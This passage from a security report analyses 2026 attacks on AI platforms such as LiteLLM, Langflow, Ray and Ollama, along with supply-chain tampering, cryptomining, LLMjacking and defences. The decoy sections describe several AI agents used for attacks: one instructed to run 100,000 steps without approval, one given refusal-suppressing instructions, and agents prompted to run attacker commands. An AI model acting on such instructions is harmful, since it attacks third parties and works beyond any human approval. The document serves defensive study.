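Model files may be especially easy to repair. In a 14-gigabyte model with seven billion weights, the damaged pieces would contain at most about 49,000 weights, or 0.0007% of the total. If left in place, some of the damaged values would probably ruin the model's output, as with ENCFORGE. But the owner could use the file's size to work out where the damaged pieces are and set those weights to zero. If the file's index was in the first piece, the owner might be able to copy it from another model with the same structure.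 The repaired model would probably work nearly as well as before. This is an inference from how Vect damages files, and Check Point Research does not report testing it.

Paying would not recover the missing nonces. In ITWeb's *VECT ransomware*, Eli Smadja of Check Point Research tells victims that "paying is not a recovery strategy" and explains that the decryption keys don't exist, though strictly speaking the key exists and the nonces are missing. This difference can mislead victims, who often ask attackers to decrypt a sample file as proof before paying. Vect can perfectly restore a small document or settings file, but it still cannot restore the company's databases or models.

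Vect also practises double extortion, so a victim might consider paying to keep stolen data private. The encryption error does not affect that threat, but the victim could not verify that the attackers had deleted their copy.

### The second tampering, in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers separated the stages of their build system and began signing their container images so that users could check where they came from. On 21 October, attackers got the project's own release system to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0, so the signature was genuine and checking it did not protect users.

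LiteLLM at first suspected that the attackers had used a recently patched vulnerability to enter one of its internal servers, but later warned that some of its early statements had been wrong. According to its final analysis, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the cause was a master key that someone had published by mistake in May. The developers noticed and marked it for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October, the attackers used the key to enter an experimental LiteLLM service and took a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. With that token they obtained two engineers' tokens, then used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

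This time the official container images were affected too, including those users get when they request the latest version. The malware again ran whenever Python started. It also searched the gateway's database for stored provider keys, which made it a more direct threat to organisations running LiteLLM as a gateway.

The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in the 101 minutes before PyPI blocked the release. At the same rate, the March versions would have had roughly 20,000 downloads in 40 minutes or nearly 90,000 in three hours. None of these figures is a count of victims, since an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

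Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. Wiz linked this to LLMjacking, in which criminals run models at someone else's expense.

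## Attacks on LiteLLM, Ray and Ollama that ended without ransomware

Most attackers who get into an AI platform want something they can use or sell immediately, so they mine cryptocurrency on the victim's machines, steal keys, or run AI models at the victim's expense. Many had the kind of access needed to deploy ransomware, so any estimate of how often intrusions into AI platforms lead to ransomware has to include theirs.

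### How LiteLLM's connection test ran commands

LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools, such as a document search or a calendar, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A user who adds a tool can ask the gateway to test the connection first. The tool may be a service elsewhere on the network or a program on the gateway's own machine. To test a local program, the gateway has to start it with a command contained in the user's request.

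This is the feature behind CVE-2026-42271. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* explains that two endpoints ran whatever command the request contained without checking the user's role. An ordinary user could run programs on the gateway, which only an administrator should have been able to do. Langflow's developers had made a similar mistake with their code checker. LiteLLM released a fix in version 1.83.7 in April 2026, and CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog in June.

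An outsider still needed an account, but in some installations attackers could get around this with CVE-2026-48710, a mistake in how Starlette checks the host name in a request. Another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, let outsiders reach a gateway's MCP functions with any token. The security company Wiz saw attackers try single-character tokens, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. This flaw affects every version before 1.84.0, so operators who had upgraded only to 1.83.7 still had it.

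### Microsoft's LiteLLM case

Microsoft published its LiteLLM investigation in August 2026. It has high confidence that the attackers got in through the exposed gateway, and the evidence is good, because their first commands came from the gateway's own process. Microsoft is less certain which vulnerabilities they used, but says the intrusion is consistent with a combination of CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710.

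The attackers took the provider keys, the master key and the connection string for the gateway's database. Their program had three ways of sending the data out, in case a firewall blocked one of the methods or the server lacked a tool it needed. They then downloaded a second program disguised as a system service. They looked for cryptocurrency miners that other criminals had installed, removed those miners' scheduled tasks, and tuned the processor to run the miner XMRig. They also added their own remote-login key and marked files so that an administrator could not easily delete them.

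With the connection string, the attackers could probably have emptied the database and left a ransom note, as JADEPUFFER's agent did on another server. But a gateway's database is of little use for extortion because it holds mainly settings and keys, which the owner can recreate or replace. A thief, however, can use a working provider key immediately. This may be why the attackers chose theft and mining, but Microsoft does not discuss their reasons. It also does not report whether anyone used the stolen keys.

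The same Microsoft report covers attacks on two other platforms, Kestra and RAGFlow. In Kestra, the intruders installed a miner. In RAGFlow, a platform for searching documents with a model, they changed the application to send them every provider key an administrator entered. The change took effect again each time the application restarted. An owner who replaced the stolen keys before cleaning the server would have handed over the new ones too. Microsoft saw no miner on that server.

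Attackers can also compromise a gateway without exploiting LiteLLM. *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes a customer of the security company Darktrace whose server, named LiteLLM-Proxy, began mining cryptocurrency on 12 June. The server had access to models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Its remote-login port was open to the internet, and Darktrace had seen many connection attempts that looked like password guessing. Darktrace had no logs from the server, so it could not confirm that a guess had succeeded. It found no link to LiteLLM's published flaws.

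The next day, somebody used another of the customer's Amazon accounts from an unfamiliar address and tried unsuccessfully to list and run Bedrock models. Arribas Lopez found too little evidence to connect these attempts to the mining.

### The PoeLLM campaign

The American telecommunications company Lumen has traced a much larger campaign back to April 2026. By early October, the campaign's malware, PoeLLM, had infected more than 3,400 servers, most in the United States and Western Europe, according to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026). Lumen's researchers think the operator speaks Italian and is motivated by money.

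From May, the operator scanned the internet mainly for LiteLLM and for Gotenberg, a program that converts documents to PDF. The operator then sent vulnerable servers a request that made them download the malware. In the sample Lumen analysed, the request went to LiteLLM's connection test. The consultancy Ankura (2026) adds that the operator combined the flaw in this test with the one in Starlette to bypass the login. LiteLLM had released a fix in April, so owners who updated promptly were probably safe from this route. Lumen has not explained how the operator got into servers running Ollama, Gotenberg or the code-hosting program Gitea.

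PoeLLM is named after the poem that infected servers use to find their control server. The operator keeps the poem on GitHub, and the malware reads the words at four fixed places in it. A dictionary inside the malware turns each word into a number, and the four numbers form an IP address. To switch to a new control server, the operator changes the words, and the infected machines work out the new address without an update. The operator had edited the poem 11 times when Lumen published its findings. Three of the 12 control servers were still active then, although Lumen was blocking traffic to all of them on its own network.

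The infected servers run two mining programs and look for further victims. Some have also begun trying passwords on remote-login services. The operator could deliver ransomware through PoeLLM's remote shell, but neither Lumen nor the press accounts mention any.

The 3,400 figure is a total for about six months. Ankura puts the daily peak at about 800 active systems. Lumen's researchers write that most victims "appear to be running" vulnerable AI software, which is a weaker finding than tracing each infection to a flaw. Their evidence comes at least partly from network traffic, which can show that a server contacted the attackers, but generally not what the server stored or whether they took anything.

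Hundreds of the victims ran Gotenberg or Gitea, which are not AI platforms. Lumen suggests in TechRadar's *'This is a first for us'* that the operator might quickly have run out of victims if it had relied on one or two flaws. The operator may have chosen AI servers largely because many were reachable and out of date. Their processors were useful for mining regardless of what the owners used them for.

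### Ray's job interface and the two ShadowRay campaigns

To train a model on a Ray cluster, a researcher sends a program to the cluster's job interface, and Ray runs it on the cluster's machines. The interface has no login because Ray's developers left network isolation to the operator. If no firewall protects the interface, anyone on the internet can submit a job.

This behaviour has the CVE number CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, the company that originally developed Ray, left it unpatched as a design decision, and people still disagree about whether it is a vulnerability.

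Anyscale's position is reasonable, since Ray is designed to run the code it receives and an owner who puts the interface on the internet has ignored the instructions. Sunkavally made much the same point about some of the early Langflow CVEs. But many owners do ignore the instructions or don't know about them, and a login would take little effort and stop most strangers. Treating the behaviour as a vulnerability also lets security scanners report it. Without a patch, a team that only checks for updates may conclude there is nothing to do, when it should be blocking access to the interface. The dispute matters less for clusters that use the token-based login Ray's developers introduced in late 2025.

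Attackers first exploited the missing login on a large scale between September 2023 and March 2024. The security company Oligo named this campaign ShadowRay and described it as the first known campaign against AI workloads. In late 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, which exploited the same missing login. Oligo thinks the second campaign may have begun in September 2024.

De Yeager reports in *ShadowRay 2.0* that the operators looked for Ray dashboards open to the internet and submitted malicious jobs, which the clusters ran like any others. Because Ray's normal function is to distribute work across machines, the attackers could move laterally and run their malware on machines that were not reachable from the internet, without needing another flaw. Infected clusters then attacked other organisations' dashboards, spreading the malware further.

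The malware mined cryptocurrency with XMRig, on clusters that often had expensive graphics processors. It shut down rival miners, took the name of an ordinary Linux process and limited its processor use to about 60%, so the owner would be less likely to notice. Oligo also found a tool for overloading websites, which the operators had aimed at production sites.

Every 15 minutes, each infected machine fetched the latest version of the malware from the code-hosting service GitLab. When the attackers lost their account there, they opened a new one on GitHub. They could apparently have replaced the miner with ransomware on every machine within 15 minutes by changing the hosted file, but De Yeager does not report that they did. Some Ray clusters would have been better targets for extortion than a gateway, because the checkpoints from a long training run can be very expensive to recreate.

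De Yeager does not say how many clusters were infected. De Yeager reports that more than 230,500 Ray servers are publicly accessible, but does not explain how they were counted or how many were vulnerable.

### How a private Ollama server becomes public

Ollama starts out much safer than Ray, because by default it listens on the loopback address, which other machines can't reach.

This becomes inconvenient when a colleague wants to use the model from another laptop, or when the owner moves the chat application into a container, which has its own loopback address and can't reach the host's. The usual fix is to make Ollama listen on all of the machine's network interfaces. This opens the model to the office network if the machine is an office computer behind a router, but to the internet if it is a rented cloud server with a public address and no suitable firewall rule. Ollama doesn't ask for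 a password in either case, and nothing looks wrong to the owner because the application now works.

Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, call this a predictable result of how developers distribute such software. They note that Ollama's documentation gives this setting for use by several people, and conclude that network exposure is the recommended arrangement. That is slightly unfair, since a company can share a model internally without opening it to the internet, although going from one to the other takes only a very small change. Hammouchi and Lenzini also point out that container software changes a machine's firewall directly, so rules the owner set with an ordinary firewall tool may not apply.

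A stranger who can reach an Ollama server can use its models or delete them through Ollama's normal functions. To run other programs on the machine, an attacker needs something more, such as the old path-traversal flaw CVE-2024-37032. According to Hammouchi and Lenzini, outsiders could exploit it with full system privileges because the server was listening on all connections.

### What the exposure counts measure

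Several research groups have scanned the internet for these platforms. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a 2025 study by Hou and colleagues that found 320,102 publicly reachable services across 15 kinds of model-serving software. Many required no login and did not encrypt connections. They tended to use the software's standard ports, which makes them easy to find.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,000 Ollama hosts over 293 days. About 23,000 of them formed a persistent core that accounted for most of the observed activity. The rest may have been test machines, home computers with changing addresses, or servers whose owners later closed them. A scan on a single day would find far fewer than 175,000. Nearly half of the hosts offered models that could call tools, which could make abuse more serious, depending on what the tools could reach.

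TrendAI, a division of Trend Micro, found more than 23,000 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet. More than 3,000 had MCP switched on, according to Voice&Data. The security company Hunt.io had counted 33,688 in *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers*. The counts might differ because the companies scanned on different dates or identified the software differently. Voice&Data does not describe TrendAI's method.

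These are counts of servers visible to scanners, not of vulnerable servers or victims. A visible LiteLLM gateway can still require a key for every request, and a company may have put it on the internet deliberately for its own customers. Some of the servers are decoys. The counts do show that an attacker has tens of thousands of possible targets for each platform, which suits automated attacks such as PoeLLM.

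### What decoys recorded

Hammouchi and Lenzini of the University of Luxembourg built a decoy called InferD that imitates 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM, Qdrant and LiteLLM. It answers every request with a prepared reply. It never runs a model or visitors' code, and the operating system blocks it from opening connections to other machines, so attackers cannot use it against anyone else.

The two researchers ran one copy for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, the first within hours. Most visitors were only looking around. About 71% of the addresses sent a single request, and nearly two thirds of all requests were for the front page or a list of models. Many of the addresses belonged to companies that routinely scan the whole internet.

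The most serious traffic was 601 requests from three addresses, in which attackers tried to use the imitation LiteLLM gateway's connection test to start a program. The two functions they used match the description of CVE-2026-42271, though Hammouchi and Lenzini do not make that connection.

The program they sent was a credential harvester. It would have searched the environment of every process on the machine, starting with LiteLLM's, for about 80 named secrets and for text formatted like known types of key. It would then have obtained the server's cloud identity and used it to open the organisation's separate secret stores. A version that arrived three days later could also collect Azure identities and search Kubernetes clusters.

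When the gateway starts a program as an MCP tool, the program is expected to reply with a description of its functions. Unusually, the harvester put the stolen credentials into that description, which the gateway would then have passed back to the attacker as the result of the test. A firewall that blocks unexpected outgoing connections is a sensible defence against most of the malware in these cases, but it would not have stopped this theft.

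InferD recorded no ransomware, but this is weak evidence about what the attackers would have done next, because a decoy that runs nothing can record only their first step. On a real server, the harvester would have run and stolen the keys, and the attackers might have returned with something else. Hammouchi and Lenzini also caution that one decoy over eight weeks can't support claims about attackers in general.

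Symantec recorded a different kind of abuse in the summer of 2026, using a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. An attacker's AI agent mistook the decoy for a working model and sent its complete instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* describes about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into web applications, copying databases and managing a botnet. The instructions were to install cryptocurrency miners and continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. When an attacker uses an exposed model this way, its owner pays for the planning of attacks on other people.

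A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a script that installs XMRig. The script was apparently meant for servers that handle video from smart cameras.

These instructions are good evidence of what the operators wanted, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* makes clear that the decoy did not carry them out. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* states that the criminals were able to steal login details, but notes that Symantec gave no number of attackers or successful break-ins. The theft seems to be something the agent was told to attempt. Symantec's total of more than 127,000 requests does not show how many break-ins succeeded, because most were scans, tests of stolen keys and searches for configuration files.

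Between March and May 2026, Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, recorded similar activity on its decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers. Three operators used the servers to provide the model behind their own tools. Two of the tools were automated systems for testing how to break into computers, and the third was a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals.

Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes requests that tried to install a custom miner with remote-access functions on an imitation Ollama server. Akamai ran the miner and found that it used no more than half of the processor and restarted within 15 minutes if stopped. The requests might not have worked on a real server. One asked the model to download and run a script, which a model can do only if it is connected to a tool that runs commands.

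Some of this traffic may not come from criminals. GreyNoise recorded a campaign against Ollama that reached 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas 2025 and concluded that the people behind it were probably security researchers or bug-bounty hunters, whom companies pay to find flaws.

### Why attackers choose mining and resale

Running models on stolen accounts, which Sysdig named LLMjacking in May 2024, has become a business. In a report of 2 November 2026, Google and its incident-response company Mandiant described several cases from that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to Infosecurity Magazine, some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before the attackers lost access.

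Often one group steals keys or cloud credentials, and another runs a service that combines many stolen accounts and sells subscriptions. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one such service, Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of leading models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Someone who supplied the service with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million.

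That is almost $2 per request, which suggests long prompts and expensive models. But the victim's bill doesn't show how much the criminals earned. Jet Night would need nearly 17,000 subscribers at its advertised price to collect $1 million in a month. The sellers can charge so little because someone else pays for the models. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports discounts of 40% to 60% at another resale service, which offered access to more than 30 model providers.

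These figures cover stolen access to models in general, and attackers did not usually gain it through an AI platform. In Mandiant's cases, they most often had a stolen cloud credential, though in one case they exploited a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but the Google findings it quotes do not include such a case.

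Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptomining, and TrendAI predicts that LLMjacking could become the most common way to profit from stolen cloud credentials in 2027. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, called it the new cryptomining in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* and said that Google had seen only a few such incidents at the beginning of 2026. The article also cites Google's finding that the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled during the year.

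These forecasts compare LLMjacking with mining. None of the sources explains why attackers so rarely use ransomware on AI platforms, but the reason may be that mining and stolen keys are profitable without the victim agreeing to pay. Mining earns money on almost any server, and a stolen key has value until its owner cancels it.

Victims pay a ransom only if they care about the data, lack a usable copy, have the money and believe that the attackers will restore the files. For many AI servers, the first or second condition doesn't hold. The owner of an Ollama server with a public Llama or Qwen model can download the model again, and the owner of a gateway can issue new keys.

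Suppose, for illustration, that a hijacked server earns $1 a day from mining. On PoeLLM's busiest days, with about 800 active systems, the operator would make $800, or $24,000 over a month of such days. A single company could pay a larger ransom, but the operator would have to find that company among hundreds of servers, work out what its data was worth and negotiate. Mining needs hardly any attention, so it may be a better choice than ransomware for an attacker with many ordinary servers, unless they have already found a valuable database.

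Mining and resale also work best if nobody notices, which is why some of these miners limited their processor use. A ransom note reveals the intrusion, and the attacker usually loses access as a result. An attacker could still mine for months and then encrypt the files, or sell the access to a ransomware group, so a case that involved only mining when researchers described it may have led to ransomware later.

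JADEPUFFER's first attack fits this reasoning fairly well, since the agent left its ransom note on a business database rather than on the Langflow host. ENCFORGE fits less well because its operator tried to hold an AI server's files to ransom, though there is no evidence that anyone paid.

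## How the attack paths compare and where they can be broken

The table compares the main cases. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) describes the LiteLLM gateway, RAGFlow and Kestra intrusions. The last column lists only losses with published evidence.

| Case | Way in | Did a fix exist? | Credentials within reach | Next system reached | Final payload | Confirmed loss |
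|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerber, April 2025 | Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Yes, for a month at most | Not published | None reported | Ransomware | None; no known victim |
| JADEPUFFER, June 2026 | Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Yes, for 15 months | Langflow's saved keys, keys in a file store | Separate MySQL and Nacos server | Encryption and deletion inside the database | Settings and databases, on Sysdig's word alone |
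| ENCFORGE, July 2026 | Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Yes, for over 15 months | Cloud keys, database logins, tokens | The container's host | Ransomware for model files | None shown |
| Tampered LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious package | No flaw to fix | Over 50 kinds of secret | Kubernetes clusters, where permissions allowed | Credential theft; Vect announced ransomware | Credentials; no encryption traced to LiteLLM |
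| Tampered LiteLLM, October 2026 | Malicious signed release | No flaw to fix | Provider keys, cloud credentials | Amazon accounts | Tests of access to models | Credentials |
| LiteLLM gateway | Probably CVE-2026-42271 with CVE-2026-48710 | Yes, by the time of the report | Provider keys, master key, database login | The gateway's database | Key theft and mining | Keys and gateway records |
| RAGFlow | Unidentified flaw | Unknown | Provider keys entered after the break-in | None reported | Key theft | Number of keys unknown |
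| Kestra | Probably CVE-2026-49869 | Not stated | Secrets of neighbouring containers | Those containers' settings, through the Docker socket | Mining and data collection | Computing time, some data |
| PoeLLM, 2026 | For LiteLLM, probably CVE-2026-42271 | Yes, since April | Not reported | Other servers on the internet | Mining | Computing time on over 3,400 servers |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Ray's job interface | No, open by design | Not counted | Rest of the cluster, other clusters | Mining | Computing time; number of clusters unknown |

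No row has a named organisation that lost its model files.

The table also has no row for Qilin, a large ransomware group that some accounts connect with LiteLLM, because nobody has published an incident in which Qilin entered through LiteLLM. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* attributes the connection to "external researchers" without naming them. CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* states that the KEV entry for that flaw names Qilin, but the copy from 8 June 2026 in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) names no group and has "Unknown" in the ransomware field. CISA may have changed the entry since.

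### Three ways from an AI platform to ransomware

The most direct path is to encrypt the compromised machine. CrowdStrike reports this for Cerber, and JADEPUFFER's agent attempted it with ENCFORGE. The attackers need permission to change files that the owner would pay to get back, but they don't need to steal credentials. The potential damage depends on what the machine stores and which shared folders it can write to.

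Attackers can also use the machine to attack another system if they can reach it over the network and, usually, have a working login. JADEPUFFER's agent had both when it reached the MySQL server, but nobody knows where the root password came from. The LiteLLM gateway intrusion is therefore better evidence that credentials found on an AI platform can give attackers access to another system. In that intrusion, the attackers found the database login on the gateway and used it from there to copy the records, but did not destroy them.

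Attackers can instead pass the stolen credentials to someone else, who may attack weeks later from a different machine without ever touching the AI platform. TeamPCP and Vect announced a plan to do this. Sophos estimates that TeamPCP's whole campaign, of which LiteLLM was one part, collected about 500,000 sets of credentials. Sophos and Dataminr both report, in nearly the same words, at least one confirmed Vect deployment that used such credentials, but neither identifies a victim.

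A control that works against one of these attacks may do nothing against another. Write-protecting a model folder doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen cloud key, and the folder still needs protection after the owner cancels the key. Keeping attackers out prevents all three attacks, except when the owner unknowingly installs the malware as part of a trusted package.

### Keeping strangers out

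An up-to-date Langflow installation would have stopped all three Langflow attacks in the table. Clark's July 2026 advice to install version 1.3.0 or later is insufficient because 1.3.0 fixes CVE-2025-3248 but not CVE-2026-0770, which attackers were already exploiting by then. CybelAngel's advice to install LiteLLM 1.83.7 is also insufficient, because that version still lets outsiders use MCP functions with any token. CybelAngel rightly adds that operators must update Starlette too.

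Defenders may also not have enough time to update. According to Wiz, attackers often write an exploit as soon as a fix appears in a project's public code, before the flaw has a CVE number. A team that waits for its scanner to report a CVE may therefore start updating after attackers already have an exploit.

The scanner may not recognise the server. Scanners identify a program by comparing its replies with a library of known ones, and Yang and colleagues note that the main libraries largely lack entries for AI tools. They built their own open-source scanner, which covers more than 75 AI components. Scanners of this kind can only find known flaws. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, found by sending overlapping requests to the inference servers vLLM and SGLang. The developers have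 confirmed ten of them. These flaws mix up users' answers, or slow or crash the server. They do not let a stranger run programs, but they suggest that many flaws remain to be found.

Taking the server off the public internet and having staff connect through a private network protects it from attackers on the internet, even when nobody knows about the flaw yet. This makes access harder for contractors and outside services. A company that sells a public chatbot can't hide the whole server, but it can usually hide the editor and administrative functions and let only chat requests through.

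An attacker who has already entered the office network can still attack a private server. Sometimes an attacker can also get to it through an employee's browser, as with CVE-2025-34291.

A login would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs to the Ray clusters in ShadowRay 2.0. Wiz lists Langflow, Ollama, Flowise and several others among the tools that ship without one. But a platform's own login gives little protection if the flaw is in the login itself or in a function that skips it, as it was in Langflow and LiteLLM. A separate login service in front of the platform can reject strangers before their requests reach the vulnerable code. Programs that call the platform then need credentials for this service too, which someone has to manage. Owners also need to replace default passwords, since attackers tried LiteLLM's default master key on Wiz's decoys.

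Requiring a login does little to protect an AI agent that has to accept messages from the public. Attackers apparently prompted agents on Wiz's decoys to run a command that contacted the attackers' server. The contact showed the attackers that the agents could run commands, and some attackers then installed a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz did not capture the prompts and inferred them from the programs that the agents started, so this method is likely but not certain. The best protection is to give a public agent no tool that can run commands. If it needs one, the tool should run on a separate machine with no credentials.

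### Limiting what an intruder can reach

According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271*, an attacker's command ran "with the privileges of the proxy process", so an intruder gains administrator rights if the gateway runs as administrator. Running the gateway under an ordinary account makes it harder for the intruder to change the system or install a lasting backdoor. Clark also recommends blocking programs from running from folders that the application can write to. This would hinder a compiled program such as ENCFORGE, but not Python code that Langflow runs itself.

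An ordinary account can still encrypt every file it has permission to change. Clark warns against letting the web application read model weights, which is good advice against theft, but write permission matters more for ransomware. A server that only loads models can use a read-only folder, and a separate account can add new models. This adds a step whenever someone updates a model. A training job has to write checkpoints, so it needs a different arrangement, such as a folder from which another system regularly copies finished files.

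These restrictions offer little protection if the container has access to the Docker socket. A Langflow operator can remove that access without losing functionality, but some workflow and monitoring tools need it.

Such tools can go through a proxy, but if its rules let the tool create containers with any settings, an intruder can still create one with full control of the host. Allowing only requests that read information is safer, but it would not have protected the secrets in Microsoft's Kestra case, because the intruders obtained them with a read request that asked Docker for the other containers' settings.

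Microsoft recommends moving provider keys out of the server's environment variables into a managed secret store, and giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit. Moving the keys stops the simplest theft, in which a program reads the environment variables and sends them out, but not theft by code running inside the gateway. Wiz saw attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the memory of the running program, which required them to know how LiteLLM stores it.

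It is therefore more important to limit what a stolen credential can do and how long it works. If the cloud credentials TeamPCP collected on 24 March had expired after an hour, they would have been useless when Vect announced its plans two or three days later, unless the thieves had already used them to create new ones. An intruder who is still on the server can usually request a fresh credential, so expiry helps mainly after the owner has removed the intruder. Short-lived credentials also take work to set up, and a long training job may fail if it can't renew them. Many model providers still issue permanent keys, and the next best protection for those is a spending limit.

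Most servers can also connect to far more of the internet than they need to. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to model providers and other approved services. This would have interfered with nearly every attack in the table, because the attackers downloaded programs, sent out stolen keys or connected to mining pools. It would also have stopped JADEPUFFER's agent from reaching the MySQL server through the Langflow host.

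The list takes effort to maintain, and developers will complain when an installation fails. It also has gaps. In the Kestra case, the attackers downloaded their miner from a public release page, and many companies allow connections to such sites. They stored some of the data they collected in Kestra itself, through its own interface, so they did not need to send it to an outside server at that point. DNS lookups can also carry small amounts of data past a firewall that checks only web traffic, so Microsoft advises filtering and logging them too.

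### Packages from trusted sources

A tampered package arrives through the owner's own update process, so a firewall or login in front of the server doesn't stop it. The FBI recommends two measures that would have helped a lot against TeamPCP.

One defense is to pin software to an exact, verified version. The FBI advises identifying a GitHub component by a hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, instead of by a version label. TeamPCP moved Trivy's labels to malicious code, but it could not have made that code match the old hash. However, pinned software stays old until somebody changes the pin, which is how servers end up with flaws that the software's developers fixed a year earlier. A hash also doesn't show whether a release is safe. Somebody who had pinned the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 would have received that release, with a valid signature.

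The other measure is to refuse packages less than, for example, seven days old. PyPI blocked the tampered LiteLLM versions within hours both times, so this rule would have prevented both infections. It works because other people install or examine new packages sooner and discover any problems.

However, waiting a week to install every package update would be dangerous, because attackers may exploit a new flaw within a day, as they did with CVE-2026-33017. A sensible compromise is to delay routine updates and let a person approve urgent security fixes early, though that person has to decide whether each fix is genuine.

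### When updating is not enough

In two situations, a company can install every update and remain exposed.

The first is an interface that is open by design, such as Ray's job interface. Fixing bugs doesn't close it, so the owner has to block the connection or turn on a login. Tom's Hardware notes that the guide for Gotenberg, one of PoeLLM's main targets, warns against putting it on the internet. In such cases the documentation may be more useful than the list of CVEs.

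An update also doesn't undo a theft that happened before it. If attackers copy a cloud key from a Langflow server on Monday and the owner updates Langflow on Tuesday, the attackers can still log in to the cloud account from their own computer on Wednesday. They no longer need the flaw because the cloud provider still accepts the key.

Revoking every credential can be difficult, as Aqua Security's incomplete clean-up of Trivy showed. TeamPCP attacked Checkmarx, another security company, in March 2026 and again in May. Sophos reports that the group then changed the description of a Checkmarx project to mock the company for failing to replace its secrets "again". This is the attackers' account, but a second intrusion within seven weeks makes it believable.

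The owner has to clean the server before entering new keys, as the RAGFlow case showed. In Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, the software security company Sonatype suggests that rebuilding an affected machine may often be safer than trying to clean it.

### Signs of an intrusion and likely false alarms

An AI gateway normally passes on requests. If it starts a command shell, a download tool or a new Python program, an attacker may be using it to run commands. Security software can detect this by recording which program started which. Wiz recommends this method because it doesn't depend on knowing the flaw, so it can catch attacks through flaws that have no CVE number yet.

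Raising an alarm whenever a platform starts a shell produces false alarms on platforms whose job includes running programs. LiteLLM starts local tools for its models, and its connection test does so by design. Kestra routinely runs scripts. On these platforms, a shell is suspicious mainly when it appears alongside other activity, such as a search for passwords or a connection to an unfamiliar address. Microsoft likewise warns that a single match may be ordinary administration and advises investigating combinations. A team can also record what its own tools normally start and raise an alarm only for anything else.

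This monitoring can miss exploitation, although Wiz writes that it works whatever the way in, because code that runs inside the application doesn't have to start another program. Langflow's code checker ran attackers' Python in its own process, and Microsoft could not identify the flaw in the RAGFlow case partly because the relevant code ran inside the server. The earliest sign in the RAGFlow case was an unusual outgoing request to an address that the attackers had supplied. The server made the request without starting another program, several days before the attackers ran code on the server. A security tester's scan would look much the same, so the owner would first want to ask whether anyone had ordered a test.

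Any request from Langflow to create a container deserves an immediate response, especially if the container would have full privileges or access to the host's whole disk. Workflow platforms that run each task in its own container create containers routinely, but a request for access to the whole disk is still unusual.

Changes to the application's own startup files are another good sign of an intrusion, and the intruders in the RAGFlow attack made such a change. Legitimate updates can also change these files, but if the owner updates only by replacing the whole container, any change inside a running container is suspicious. Names are a less reliable sign. On one of Wiz's Langflow decoys, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where an administrator might expect to find AI software.

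Clark recommends an alarm for large numbers of model files that suddenly gain ENCFORGE's extension. An attacker can easily choose another extension, so it would be better to watch for any change to finished weights, which nobody normally edits. This can cause false alarms, because training jobs delete old checkpoints, download tools often save a file under a temporary name first, and converting a model to another format can rewrite many files at once. The owner can avoid most of them by keeping finished models in a separate folder. Some files are already damaged by the time the alarm sounds, so it is useful only if it automatically stops the program or disconnects the storage.

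### A small company's Langflow server

A hypothetical company of 20 people runs an old version of Langflow on a rented cloud server that is open to the internet. Langflow runs in a container as administrator, with access to the Docker socket. The same host runs the company's billing database in another container. Langflow's environment holds a permanent cloud key that can read and delete all the company's stored documents and run commercial models. A shared folder holds three public models and one private model that the company trained on its own data. Rebuilding the private model would cost $75,000, the bottom of Clark's estimated range.

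If an attacker breaks in on Saturday morning and nobody notices until Monday, they can encrypt the models, destroy the billing database through the host, and copy or delete the documents. They can also sell access to the commercial models. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports charges above $100,000 in a day. Two days at that rate would cost $200,000, though this is a bad case and assumes the company's account limits allow it. Adding the private model brings the total to $275,000, plus the value of the database and documents.

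The company first removes the Docker socket. The billing database is now much harder to reach, because the attacker would need its password and a network connection to it. The $275,000 is unchanged, since the model folder and cloud key are still inside the Langflow container.

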